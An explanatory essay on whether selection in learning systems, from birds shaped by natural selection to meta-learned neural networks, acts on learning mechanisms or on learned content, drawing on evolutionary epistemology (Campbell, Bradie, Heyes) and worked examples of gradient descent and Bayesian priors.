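# Whether selection in learning systems acts on learning mechanisms or on learned content

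## What a learning system is made of, and what can be selected in it

A learning system is anything that changes its behaviour in response to data, such as a young bird that comes to fear a snake or a computer program that sorts photographs more accurately after training on labelled examples. An outside process usually shapes the system too. Natural selection shapes the bird, and engineers and their training programs shape the software. Such a process can improve the learning mechanism, which is whatever in the system determines how it changes its behaviour in response to new data. It can also improve the learned content, which is what the system has taken from particular data, such as a fact, an association or a fitted skill.

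A bird that learns to recognise a new predator in two encounters has a better learning mechanism than one that needs ten, while a bird that has learned to avoid brown snakes has gained content. Philosophers of knowledge made a similar distinction between the evolution of cognitive mechanisms and the evolution of ideas. The distinction is fairly easy to see in animals, because parents pass genes to their young, but much of what an animal has learned is lost when it dies. It is harder to see in an artificial neural network, where the same set of numbers may hold both mechanism and content, and one procedure may change them together.

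### The parts of a small network

A small network that recognises handwritten digits illustrates the parts of a learning system. It takes a grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels and has 784 input units, one per pixel. These connect to 30 units in a middle layer, which connect to 10 output units, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Each middle and output unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a bias, and applies a fixed function that maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The network's answer is the digit whose output unit has the highest value.

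The architecture is this fixed layout of units, operations and the connections between them. The weights and biases are the parameters, and this network has 23,860 of them. Their values before training, which are usually random, are called the initialisation. Their values after training are called the trained parameters. Whatever the network has learned from its example pictures is in the difference between these two sets of values.

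The learning rule is the procedure that turns data and current parameters into new parameters. For the digit network, a person wrote this rule as a few lines of the training program, outside the network. So "the learner" here has to mean the network and the training program together. In a brain, the same tissue serves as both the network and the training program.

The last component is momentary activity, the numbers passing through the units while the network processes one picture. In the digit network, these numbers are replaced when the next picture arrives. Other networks have connections that loop back, so earlier inputs still affect the response to later ones. Such a network can adapt to recent inputs without changing its weights.

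### The gradient descent update

The usual learning rule for neural networks is some version of gradient descent. One update is:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

or, in symbols, θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η∇L(θₙ), where θ stands for all the parameters at once, η for the step size and L for the loss.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, such as the average squared difference between the outputs and the right answers. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which is how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size, also called the learning rate, sets how far the parameters move. In practice, the training program estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, because using all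 of them for every update would take too long.

An example with one parameter illustrates this. Suppose the loss is (θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3 and has gradient 2(θ − 3). Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, the first update moves θ to 0.6, the second moves it to 1.08, and after ten updates it is about 2.68. Starting from 2.5 with the same step size, θ reaches 2.68 in two updates. With a step size of 1, θ never converges from 0, because it alternates between 6 and 0. With a step size of 0.5, θ reaches 3 in one update from any start.

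Someone who wants this learner to do better can move its start or change its rule, but the two improvements may not carry over equally well when the task changes. If the best value becomes −7, a start at 2.5 is worse than a start at 0, while a step size of 0.5 still reaches the best value in one update. A good step size also depends on the task, however. If the loss doubles to 2(θ − 3)², a learner that starts at 0 with the same step size alternates between 0 and 6 forever.

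Learning rules can be more complex than this. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, the philosopher Grimmer writes one in which the step size varies over time and a matrix rescales the gradient before each update. Grimmer's version has a plus sign because it maximizes a measure of success instead of minimizing a measure of error. In the simplest case, the matrix gives each connection its own plasticity, so some connections change readily and others hardly at all. The rule can then protect what a connection already encodes by keeping its plasticity low.

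### Natural selection

In the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1978 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* discusses at length, natural selection needs three things. Individuals of a species differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs catch more prey, starve less often and leave more young, which also have long legs. Over many generations, the trait spreads.

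Philosophers have found gaps in these conditions. Samir Okasha pointed out that a population may not change even when a trait is associated with having more offspring and offspring resemble their parents in that trait, because the parents who breed most may be the ones whose young resemble them least. Biologists and philosophers also use "selection" in two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "capacious" and "focused". The capacious sense covers the whole cycle, including inheritance, while the focused sense covers only the sorting, in which some variants do better than others because of how they differ. An engineer who trains ten networks and keeps the best one is selecting only in the focused sense, because no network has reproduced.

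The phrase "what selection acts on" is also ambiguous. The philosopher David Hull distinguished two meanings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* recounts. A replicator is the thing that gets copied, and the standard example is a gene. An interactor is the thing that does well or badly in its environment, such as an individual deer. When a hawk hunts a bird, the interactor is the whole bird, including what the bird has learned about hawks. That learned content can determine whether the bird survives, and so which genes reach the next generation, even though the content itself is not in the genes.

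### Inner and outer loops

Grimmer's running example is a species of bird whose young must learn to recognise new predators in each generation. One generation has to pick out alligators against murky water, and the next brown snakes against dry red earth. Grimmer models the visual part of the bird's brain as a neural network. The genes set the network's initialisation and learning rule, and Grimmer keeps the architecture the same in every bird, mainly to simplify the exposition. After each attack, the learning rule adjusts the network's parameters. The inner loop is this learning within one task or one lifetime.

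Each failure to identify a predator carries some chance of death, and the birds that survive childhood breed once. If that chance is one in ten, a bird that makes three mistakes while learning has a 73 percent chance of living to breed, and a bird that makes ten has a 35 percent chance, even if both end up equally good at identifying predators. The survivors' young inherit their genes, with small mutations. They do not inherit the adjusted parameters, which would be of limited use because the predators are new. This process, which changes the learner between tasks or lifetimes according to how well its inner loop did, is called the outer loop. Over many generations, it makes the species better at learning to identify predators.

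Grimmer suggests that the genes might come to encode an initialisation with abilities useful against any predator, such as detecting edges and separating foreground from background. The learning rule might change as well. Grimmer presents these ideas as speculations about a model, and nobody has observed such changes in a real flock.

The inner loop can be observed in wild birds. In *Nestling birds learn socially to eavesdrop on heterospecific alarm calls*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) played two unfamiliar songs to broods of wild Daurian redstarts in north-eastern China, shortly before the young left the nest. The songs came from species absent from the area in the breeding season. Six times over one day, the researchers paired one song with redstart alarm calls and played the other without them. Across the 95 broods analysed, nestlings became more likely to fall silent at the song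 that had been paired with alarm calls, but not at the other. The difference held on both of the following days. No nestling saw a predator during the experiment. The experiment did not compare birds with different genes, so it bears only on the inner loop, although Zhang and colleagues argue that heavy nest predation should put nestlings under strong selection to respond to signs of danger.

Real birds can also pass learned content to other birds, so it can outlive the bird that acquired it. Grimmer's model leaves this route out. *Social learning and culture in birds*, a review, describes American crows that had been captured by people in distinctive masks. Other crows, including juveniles with no experience of the capture, began mobbing anyone in those masks, and the habit lasted at least five years in the population. The review treats this as cultural transmission.

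The same two loops run when engineers train a network on many tasks. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020), a survey that is the source of the standard terms, defines a task as a dataset together with a loss. For example, each task might supply a few labelled pictures of unfamiliar animals and some further pictures as a test. In the inner loop, the training program sets the parameters to the current initialisation and runs a few gradient descent updates on the labelled pictures. It then measures the loss on the test pictures and discards the fitted parameters, just as what a bird has learned is lost when it dies. In the outer loop, the program shifts the initialisation in the direction that would have lowered the test loss after those same few updates. The next task starts from the new initialisation.

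In the notation of Hospedales and colleagues, ω stands for whatever the outer loop may change and θ for what the inner loop changes. The outer loop looks for the ω that gives the smallest total, over all the tasks, of

L_meta(θ*(ω))

where θ*(ω) is the set of parameters that the inner loop reaches on a task when it learns in the way ω lays down, and L_meta is the outer loop's own loss, here the error on the test pictures. The dependence goes one way. The inner loop's result depends on ω, but the inner loop cannot alter ω while it runs, much as a bird's learning cannot rewrite its genes.

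The survey's list of what ω can be includes the initialisation, the learning rule, the architecture, the loss that the inner loop minimises, the order in which examples arrive, and the training examples. An outer loop doesn't need a population. It can use evolutionary search, reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), or gradient descent, as in the animal pictures. Engineers have recently applied the scheme outside the network too. In *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), the inner loop improves the harness, meaning the software around an AI agent, for one task, and the outer loop improves the blueprint for improving harnesses. The blueprint's score depends only on the best result it reaches on each task, whereas every mistake Grimmer's birds make while learning counts against them, so the two outer loops favour somewhat different kinds of learner.

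"Inner" and "outer" are also relative terms. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) gives two biological readings of them. In the first, the inner loop is the activity of the cortex during a single episode, and the outer loop is the slow change in connection strengths over a lifetime. In the second, that slow change is the inner loop and evolution is the outer loop. Knowing that a network's weights changed is therefore not enough to tell which loop was running.

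### The question in three parts

A selecting process that improves a learner could be acting on any of several things. In the bird's case, genes get copied, whole birds live or die, a way of learning persists across generations, and a particular piece of knowledge about snakes may have determined which birds survived. An initialisation is hard to classify as learning mechanism or learned content even in the one-parameter example, because a start at 2.5 speeds up learning and is also most of the answer.

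The answer may differ between three kinds of training. Meta-learning is training in which an outer loop improves the initialisation, the learning rule or both. Architecture search is automated search over network layouts, each scored by how well it performs, usually after training. Object-level training is ordinary training on the task, with no outer loop explicitly rewarding good learning; the digit network is an example. These kinds of training can produce similar results. For example, engineers often take parameters from object-level training on one task and use them as the initialisation for another. Hospedales and colleagues do not count this as meta-learning, because no objective scored those parameters by how well a network learns from them. These definitions do not settle whether that difference in scoring changes what the process selects.

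The last issue is whether the question still makes sense when gradient descent does the selecting. Grimmer derives a mathematical link between natural selection and gradient-following, under particular assumptions. But plain gradient descent on the digit network has one set of parameters, with no rival variants, offspring or deaths. Each update can change all 23,860 parameters at once, each according to its effect on the loss, and nothing marks a parameter as part of a mechanism or of the content. Even when engineers set up two loops, they sometimes merge them to save computation. *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (2021), for example, optimises the parameters and the things that govern their learning at the same time.

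## How evolutionary epistemology separates mechanisms from ideas

Evolutionary epistemology is the study of knowledge from the point of view of evolution. It starts from the fact that evolution produced the brains and senses that people and other animals use to know things. The psychologist Donald Campbell coined the name in 1974, but the approach goes back to nineteenth-century writers such as Charles Darwin, Herbert Spencer and William James. The name came to cover two kinds of research, and in 1986 the philosopher Michael Bradie gave each its own label.

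### Bradie's two programmes

The evolution of epistemological mechanisms (EEM) is the study of how brains, senses and motor systems evolved, including how bats came to find their way by echoes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* explains that this is a straightforward extension of evolutionary biology, because brains and eyes are parts of bodies. The evolutionary epistemology of theories (EET) covers ideas, scientific theories, standards of reasoning and culture, including questions such as why chemists dropped the phlogiston theory of burning. Ideas and culture have no genes, so researchers in EET borrow models and metaphors from biology.

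Bradie's labels only roughly match the distinction between learning mechanisms and learned content. EEM includes parts of an animal that do no learning, such as the lens of the eye. EET mostly concerns ideas that a community shares, but learned content also includes what a single animal learns, such as a bird's fear of brown snakes. EET also doesn't have to involve selection. Michael Ruse and Nicholas Rescher, for example, tried to ground standards of reasoning in biology without claiming that knowledge itself grows by selection.

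Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the scientific study of animal behaviour, worked on mechanisms. Immanuel Kant had argued that people bring categories to experience instead of learning them from it. Lorenz agreed that each person is born with such categories, but argued that the species had acquired them through natural selection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* gives his view as "ontogenetically a priori and phylogenetically a posteriori", meaning prior to experience for the individual but not for the species. Lorenz compared the brain to a horse's hoof, which suits the ground of the steppe because horses evolved there. The inborn categories can fail in unfamiliar conditions, as a hoof can on unfamiliar ground.

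Karl Popper, Stephen Toulmin and David Hull wrote mainly about ideas. Popper argued that scientists make bold guesses and then try to refute them, so the theories that last are those that survive testing. Toulmin described a pool of concepts, like a gene pool, to which scientists contribute through journals and conferences. These concepts compete, and one can win for social as well as scientific reasons. Hull, who also distinguished replicators from interactors, applied evolutionary models to how scientists cooperate and compete.

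Campbell is harder to place. In his last paper, *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (1997), he put Lorenz under EEM and Popper, Toulmin and Hull under EET, but he called his own approach "general selection theory". It treats biological evolution as just one example of selection, alongside trial-and-error learning and the immune system's response to a toxin. *La noción de “variación ciega”* (2004), a Spanish-language article on how concepts change, lists Popper and Campbell as defenders of both programmes.

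### Individual lifetimes and species history

Bradie's distinction is about what changes. Biologists also distinguish ontogeny, the development of one individual, from phylogeny, the history of its lineage. A brain develops within one life, and the brains of a species change over many generations. A person's beliefs change between childhood and old age, and a science changes over centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this distinction cuts across Bradie's, which allows four kinds of theory.

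| | Within one lifetime | Across generations |
|---|---|---|
| **Brains and senses (EEM)** | Gerald Edelman and Jean-Pierre Changeux: selection among neural structures as a brain develops | Lorenz: natural selection gave the species its inborn categories |
| **Ideas, behaviour and norms (EET)** | Popper: a person's guesses and their refutation. B. F. Skinner: behaviour that brings a reward recurs | Popper, Toulmin and Hull: competition between scientific ideas |

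Edelman's theory, neural Darwinism, is roughly that a developing brain forms many varied groups of connections, and experience then strengthens some and weakens others. Skinner explicitly modelled his theory of learning from reward on natural selection, but he fits his cell only loosely because he wrote about behaviour rather than ideas. Popper appears in both columns because he and his followers applied the same account to one person's learning and to the history of science.

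The two columns of the table contain mostly the same kind of theory, since every theory in it explains a good result by variation and selection. This may be surprising, because most biologists think that bodies develop by processes quite unlike natural selection.

The table also shows why "inherited" and "learned" are poor substitutes for "mechanism" and "idea". If Edelman is right, an individual's experience shapes brain mechanisms as well as beliefs. People can also pass ideas down through many generations without genes, and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, a former student of Campbell's, has argued that some cognitive mechanisms are passed down this way too.

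### Why success in one programme doesn't support the other

Bradie held that the two programmes "do not stand or fall together", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A good explanation of brains by natural selection gives no warrant, in itself, for explaining ideas by selection, and the reverse also holds. The reasoning from brains to ideas breaks down as follows:

1. Suppose that natural selection produced the brain structures that people think with.
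2. That selection worked through genes and numbers of offspring.
3. New ideas arise through thinking, and they spread through teaching, argument and publication. The facts about genes and offspring don't settle whether thinking and teaching also work by selection.
4. A selection account of ideas therefore needs evidence of its own.

An evolved brain can produce some answers without trial and error. As an example of routine expertise, *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) describes a mathematician who finds the roots of a quadratic equation by putting three numbers into a formula, knowing that the result will be right.

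The reasoning from ideas to brains fails for a similar reason:

1. Suppose that scientists propose rival theories, and that the theories that survive testing spread.
2. This requires brains that can propose and test theories, but it would work the same way however those brains came about.
3. The relevant brain structures might exist because they helped with some other task, or because of some process other than selection.
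4. The success of a selection account of science is therefore no evidence that natural selection favoured those structures for making people better at knowing things.

There is a fairly strong reason to take the third step seriously for science. Heintz (2018) points out in *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology* that science is far too recent to be a biological function of the human brain, which evolved while people were hunter-gatherers.

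It is tempting to think that shared mathematics could close the gap. If *p* is the share of a population that belongs to some type, *w* is that type's fitness (its growth rate) and *w̄* is the average fitness, then the type's share in the next generation is

p′ = p × w / w̄

Suppose a type makes up 10 percent of a population and has a fitness of 1.5, while everything else has a fitness of 1. The average fitness is 1.05, so the type's share rises to about 14 percent. The same calculation works for birds with a certain gene and for people with a certain belief. But the birds' fitness depends on births and deaths, while the belief's fitness depends on how often people pass it on or reject it. Someone still has to show that a selection model fits each case.

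Bradie's claim rules out an inference from one programme to the other, but not all connections between them. Gontier and Bradie (2021), in *Evolutionary Epistemology*, repeat that it is "not obvious" that what explains cognitive mechanisms can explain theories. They also redraw the two programmes, so that one covers how knowledge evolves in anything from molecules to technology and the other covers how people know about evolution. This division puts brains and much of culture in the same programme, so it no longer separates mechanisms from ideas.

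### Campbell's nested hierarchy

In 1960 Campbell claimed that every genuine increase in knowledge, and every improvement in the fit between a system and its environment, depends on blind variation and selective retention. Variants arise without foresight about which will work, a consistent process selects among them, and the successful ones are preserved. If this is true everywhere, it applies to both brains and ideas and would connect the two programmes.

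Animals don't do everything by blind trial and error, and Campbell explained this by arguing that selection produces shortcuts. An animal with no sight or memory can only find a way through rocks by bumping into them. An animal with eyes can reject a blocked route by looking at it, and one with a good memory can reject the route without being there. Campbell called this vicarious selection because looking substitutes for bumping into things. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, in a passage quoted in the preface to Campbell's last paper, give reward and punishment as another example. Natural selection has shaped what feels good and bad, so an animal usually learns behaviour that helps it to survive. For example, a bitter taste makes a bird spit out a berry that might otherwise have poisoned it.

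Campbell thought that these processes were nested. Natural selection produced vision, vision supports thought, and thought supports science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the ten levels in his 1974 version. The first two are problem solving without memory, as in bacteria that search for food, and substitutes for movement, such as echolocation. Next come habit, instinct, thought supported by vision, thought supported by memory, imitation, language, cultural transmission and science. He also claimed that each shortcut is itself a product of earlier blind variation and selection, and that it still involves blind variation when it operates. For example, a person planning a route imagines several and drops the ones that fail.

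This hierarchy makes it hard to separate mechanism cleanly from content, because the same thing can be a product at one level and a mechanism at another. In Campbell's view, a shortcut contains "wisdom about the environment". An inborn expectation about the world is therefore a bit like learned content for the species, which acquired it through the deaths of animals without it, but for the individual animal it is part of the mechanism with which learning begins. Lorenz's categories also play both roles.

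Something similar can happen within one lifetime. In *Where Guesses Come From*, Stein and Lipton (1989) describe a chemist trying to explain a compound's behavior. She first considers explanations that worked for similar compounds, partly because of what she has learned from earlier chemistry. This rule of thumb began as learned content, but it now affects what she learns from new data, so it is also part of her learning mechanism.

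Campbell's list also has no obvious level at which EEM ends and EET begins. Imitation depends on an evolved ability, but the imitator uses it to acquire another animal's discovery. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Campbell didn't think learned behaviour could pass directly from one brain to another, so the imitator has to learn it again by trial and error.

In 1960 Campbell counted as knowledge any stored programme that adapts an organism to its environment, which included inherited bodily form. By 1995 he thought this definition made it needlessly hard to talk to other philosophers, so he limited the word to the shortcuts. These still included a bat's echolocation, a blind person's exploration with a cane and the improvement of beliefs through dialogue. The change separates knowledge from bodily form but not mechanisms from ideas, because perception and discussion both count as knowledge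 processes.

It is also unclear what makes one process a stand-in for another. *The Organization of Knowledge* (Cambridge University Press, online 2022) argues that Campbell left this relation unexplained. It proposes looking at how the stand-in regulates an organism's behaviour and internal state.

Mechanism and content are easier to tell apart once one specifies a learner and a period of time. Over one bird's life, its inborn expectations are part of the mechanism, and its fear of brown snakes is content. But natural selection produced those expectations over the history of the species, and calling them mechanism leaves out where they came from.

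### The dispute over blind variation

Campbell's premise can connect brains to ideas only if ideas also vary blindly. A genetic mutation is blind in that its probability doesn't depend on whether it would help the organism. Scientific hypotheses don't seem to arise this way. Stein and Lipton remark that if conjectures were random, it would be a miracle that astronomers usually produce hypotheses about asteroids rather than steroids.

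However, "blind" doesn't have to mean "random". Someone who tries every combination of a lock in order is being systematic, but doesn't know which combination will open it. Simonton, the most prominent defender of Campbell's theory in psychology, acknowledges that he had wrongly equated blindness with randomness. Campbell later tried the word "unjustified" instead of "blind", but it never caught on.

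Campbell's reply to the main objection was that even if background knowledge narrows the range of a scientist's guesses, that knowledge came from earlier blind variation and selection. A guess must also be blind to the extent that it goes beyond what anyone knows, because if the scientist could foresee that it was right, the knowledge would already exist.

Stein and Lipton defend this reply in two ways. They argue that some guidance is an illusion, and illustrate this with a confidence trick described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a swindler writes to 1,024 gamblers before a match, telling half of them that one team will win and the other half that it will lose. The swindler then drops everyone who received the wrong prediction and repeats the process. After five matches, 32 people have seen five correct predictions and may think the swindler can see the future. Failed hypotheses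 can be just as hard to see, because a scientist may have discarded them unconsciously, forgotten them, or hit on the right one by luck and made up a justification afterwards.

But Stein and Lipton don't think luck alone could have produced Kepler's laws of planetary motion. They compare a complex theory to a wing, which could hardly have appeared in a single mutation. Half a wing is no use for flying, but it may have helped an animal trap insects, so natural selection could have kept it. In the same way, people may keep a rule of thumb because it is useful for one purpose and later use it to guide guesses about something else. Stein and Lipton accept that some of these rules are innate, but argue that many came from earlier blind variation within human thought.

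Heintz accepts natural selection as an explanation of brain mechanisms but rejects extending it to scientific ideas. The molecular processes that produce mutations have nothing to do with why some organisms leave more offspring, whereas in science the same abilities and background knowledge help both to produce an idea and to make it successful. Newton invented calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and its usefulness there contributed to its success. Heintz grants that many shortcuts come from natural selection, but he finds little support in cognitive psychology for the claim that they also contain blind variation, and he doubts that learning in general works this way.

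Heintz also objects to the "retention" half of the theory. Scientists rarely try to copy an idea exactly. They reinterpret it and apply it to new problems, so each person's version differs somewhat. If the versions remain similar, this may be because people with similar minds and training interpret the idea similarly, rather than because they copy it faithfully.

Part of the disagreement is about what "blind" means. Heintz is asking whether the causes of an idea are connected to the causes of its success. Simonton instead defines blindness by how little a person knows in advance about whether an idea will be useful. He scores the creativity of an idea as

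c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

where *p* is the initial probability of having the idea, *u* is its final usefulness and *v* is the person's prior knowledge of that usefulness, all on a scale from 0 to 1. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores about 0.41. If v is 1, the score is always 0. Newton could have known exactly which problems he wanted to solve without knowing whether a particular method would work, in which case his guesses were guided in Heintz's sense and partly blind in Simonton's.

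Simonton's definition rescues the theory by counting an idea as creative only when its usefulness was not fully known in advance. Creative ideas are then at least partly blind by definition, which tells us little about how people come up with them. Gary Cziko, who defends selection theory in *Universal Selection Theory*, acknowledges that it can look like a tautology but argues that it can also be stated in a more falsifiable way. A falsifiable version would have to include something like Campbell's claim that thinking involves blind trials at every level, and Heintz finds the evidence weakest for that claim. Campbell's premise therefore doesn't yet seem to answer Bradie's caution about moving from brains to ideas. How strictly selection requires blindness also matters for gradient descent, which computes a direction of improvement before each update.

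Campbell thought the two cases would differ even if ideas did evolve by selection. In his last paper, he argued that natural selection gives people some reason to trust their eyes, because it would have weeded out eyes that regularly misled their owners. It gives no similar reason to trust scientific theories, because people publish, teach and believe ideas for many reasons that have nothing to do with truth. He noted that the evolutionary model of science applied equally well to the Appalachian churches some of his relatives attended. Languages also evolve without becoming adapted to their surroundings. Portuguese is not adapted to Portugal, he wrote, and Romanian would do just as well there with a dozen or so extra words for gathering cork.

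## Four tests for telling a mechanism from content

Choosing a learner and a period of time makes mechanism and content easier to tell apart, but someone still has to decide which parts of that learner are which. There are four tests they could use:

| Test | Question | Mechanism | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Location** | Where is the information? | In the genome | In the brain |
| **Inheritance** | How does it reach the next generation? | Through genes | Through social learning, or not at all |
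| **Speed** | How quickly does it change? | Over many generations | Within one lifetime |
| **Function** | What does it do? | It determines how the learner uses new data | It results from particular data |

In most animals, the four tests agree. The learning rule of Grimmer's birds is encoded in their genome, passes from parent to young, changes only over many generations, and determines how a bird's brain responds to each attack. A bird's fear of brown snakes is stored in its own brain, usually disappears when the bird dies, can form after a few encounters, and results from those encounters.

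Associative learning, the ability to learn that one event predicts another or that an action brings a reward, is an example from real animals. According to Heyes (2018), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, researchers have found it in every group of vertebrates and invertebrates where they have looked. Natural selection has modified it over many millions of years, apparently without any major change in the human line. The associations an animal learns depend on its own experience.

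The tests agree because of how animals work, but the definitions don't guarantee that they will. Genes are separate from what the brain learns, and they change slowly because selection acts on them only between generations. Where mechanisms don't depend on genes in this way, the tests can disagree.

### Reading and imitation

Heyes calls cognitive mechanisms "mills" and the beliefs and behaviour that people acquire "grist". Researchers widely agree that people learn grist from each other. Heyes argues that they also learn mills from each other, so culture shapes "not just what we think but how we think it". *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* treats this as her distinctive claim. Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2019), in *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology*, think she exaggerates its novelty, because Michael Tomasello had already argued that shared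 intentions changed how people think about the entire world.

Reading is Heyes's clearest case. Readers have brain mechanisms dedicated to reading. Writing is only five or six thousand years old, which is too recent for natural selection to have produced genes for these mechanisms. Children acquire them through lessons, demonstrations and correction. Heyes tells one reading mechanism from another by what each can do. For example, one child may be able to read aloud only words with regular spelling, while another can also read irregular words like "yacht".

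Reading counts as content under the location, inheritance and speed tests, because a child's ability to read is in the brain, comes from other people and develops within a few years. But it also determines what the child can learn from any new page, so it is a mechanism under the functional test. Because it also results from particular data, the child's lessons, it meets both descriptions in the last row of the table.

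The location test doesn't give a completely clear answer here either. Reading uses a part of the visual brain that evolved to pick out the contours of objects, so genes contribute to it even though there are no genes for reading.

Heyes's case for imitation is more controversial. A boy who copies a man putting his hands behind his back can't see his own hands, so it is puzzling how his brain finds the matching movement. In the late 1970s, researchers reported that newborn babies could imitate facial expressions, which suggested that genes supply this ability. Some laboratories replicated the finding, but a large study in 2016 tested eleven gestures and found that newborns imitated none of them.

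Heyes proposes instead that people learn links between the sight of a movement and the command to make it. They learn these links by watching their own hands, by looking in mirrors and by interacting with people who copy them. She gives two kinds of evidence:

- **Training changes imitation.** Adults don't usually imitate robots. After a short period in which they made the same movements as a robot they were watching, they imitated robots as much as they imitated people.
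- **Imitation has the limits one would expect from learned links.** People who had watched someone press a sequence of keys could reproduce it with the same fingers in the same positions. They could not do it with their hands crossed, or with their thumbs.

Training studies show that experience can alter imitation, but not that experience built it. Heyes calls her argument an inference to the best explanation. According to Nichols and colleagues, she also accepts that a few links may be innate, such as those for smiling and frowning. The case that experience built the mechanism is stronger for reading, which was invented too recently for a genetic explanation. Imitation has no comparable date.

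The brain-imaging study *Are there dedicated neural mechanisms for imitation?* bears on a different part of Heyes's theory, her view that most learning from other people uses the same general mechanisms as learning alone. Participants performed a sequence of actions after watching a hand do it, after a "ghost" demonstration without a person, or after a text demonstration. Their brain activity during the performance differed after the hand demonstration, although the researchers had matched the actions for difficulty and visual feedback. The researchers concluded that different mechanisms are involved. But Heyes already treats imitation as a specialised mechanism, and the result doesn't show whether genes or culture produced it.

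If Heyes is right about imitation, learned content can become a learning mechanism. A link between the sight of a movement and the movement itself is an association, a standard example of learned content. One such link lets a person copy only one movement, but a large set lets them learn a new dance by watching it, because together the links connect the brain's ability to learn sequences of sights with its ability to learn sequences of movements. There is no obvious number of links at which the content becomes a mechanism.

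Selection could also act on such a mechanism without acting on genes. Heyes imagines two groups of people, one of which has more links for whole-body movements. Its members cooperate better in rituals, hunting and fighting, so the group attracts more members or gives rise to more new groups. This is only a thought experiment, and Heyes says measuring how reliably people pass on mechanisms would require a radically new kind of research.

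She also argues that mechanisms of this sort need to change quickly because they deal with things that change quickly, such as who in a group is worth learning from, which is the opposite of what the speed test assumes. Natural selection could in principle make a culturally inherited mechanism inborn. Nichols and colleagues read her book as predicting this, but Heyes says in the précis that she looked for evidence of it and found none. If it did happen, the location and inheritance tests would give different results, even though the mechanism still did the same job.

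### Priors

Some critics replied to Heyes that inborn and culturally inherited mechanisms are two ends of a range, with most human abilities somewhere in between. They also questioned her view that the inborn part of human learning is mostly general-purpose. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, an estimate of how likely something is before any data arrive, and adjusts it by a fixed formula. The formula is the same for every topic, but natural selection could have produced many specialised learners that use it, each with a prior suited to faces, snakes or some other part of the world.

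This argument concerns what natural selection could have produced, and evidence is needed to show that it did. Such priors could explain prepared learning, in which animals learn some dangers more readily than others. A related suggestion is genetic accommodation, which is roughly the idea that genes evolve to adjust how a trait develops in response to experience. Heyes objects in *Testing cognitive gadgets* that accepting it would leave research on the origins of human cognition without empirical constraints.

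Priors are a hard case for the distinction whether or not the critics are right, because a prior is both a belief about the world and part of a learning procedure. Suppose a bird estimates how likely a new kind of animal is to attack. A simple Bayesian formula for its estimate after *n* encounters, *k* of them attacks, is

estimate = (s × m + k) / (s + n)

where *m* is the bird's prior estimate and *s* is the strength of the prior, measured as the number of encounters it is worth. Suppose also that birds flee from anything with an estimated chance of attack of at least 80 percent, and that a new predator attacks at every encounter:

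| Bird | Prior estimate (*m*) | Strength (*s*) | Attacks before it flees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| B | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| C | 90% | 2 | 0 |

Birds A and B start with the same estimate but learn at very different speeds, so the strength of the prior looks like mechanism. Bird C differs from A only in its estimate, which looks like content. But the strength also contains information about the world. A strong prior works better if most kinds of animal are about equally dangerous, and a weak one if some kinds always attack and others never do.

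A Bayesian learner also uses its latest estimate as the prior for the next encounter. After three attacks, bird A has an estimate of 80 percent with a strength of 5. A peaceful encounter then lowers its estimate to 67 percent, but would have lowered its original estimate to 33 percent. What the bird has learned affects how it responds to new data, so a careless version of the functional test would count everything a Bayesian learner knows as mechanism.

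We can avoid this by checking how widely the effect extends. If the bird keeps a separate estimate for each kind of animal, its estimate for brown snakes affects only what it learns about brown snakes, while the strength of its original prior affects what it learns about every new animal.

### Stored programs

A computer keeps programs and data in the same memory, so location can't distinguish them. The digit network's training program is a text file. A program that copies files handles it like any other string of characters. A compiler takes it as input and translates it into machine instructions, which the processor then carries out as a procedure.

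The inheritance and speed tests also fail to tell mechanism from content here. An engineer can copy the learning rule and the trained parameters to another computer in the same way. Changing the step size from 0.1 to 0.5 takes a few seconds, while the parameters may take hours or weeks to train.

The weights of a neural network can have this double role too. A hypernetwork generates the weights of another network. Those weights are the first network's output, but they determine how the second network processes its input. Whether they count as data or procedure depends on which network we consider.

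The same is true of the training program. It is part of the mechanism by which the digit network learns, but an automated system that writes and improves training programs may have learned to produce it.

### Update speed in *Nested Learning*

The optimiser is the part of a training program that applies the learning rule. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nested Learning* that the optimiser and the architecture are fundamentally the same kind of thing. They use "architecture" to mean a working network with its weights and memory, not just its fixed layout.

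Behrouz and colleagues describe both a language model and an optimiser as associative memories, which learn to connect one set of items with another. A language model's memory connects pieces of text, while an optimiser's memory stores information about gradients. The two differ in the data they learn from and in their level, which depends on update frequency. Behrouz and colleagues define this as the number of updates per unit of time, where one unit is one update step on one data point. If two components update equally often but one needs the other's new value to calculate its own, the one calculated first counts as faster.

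They illustrate this with the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In an ordinary transformer, some blocks apply a weight matrix that stays fixed while the model processes a text. Behrouz and colleagues compare this with a version in which the corresponding matrix changes with every piece of the text. The formula for the block's output has the same form in both versions, but they differ in when the matrix changes, so the second can adapt to the text as it goes.

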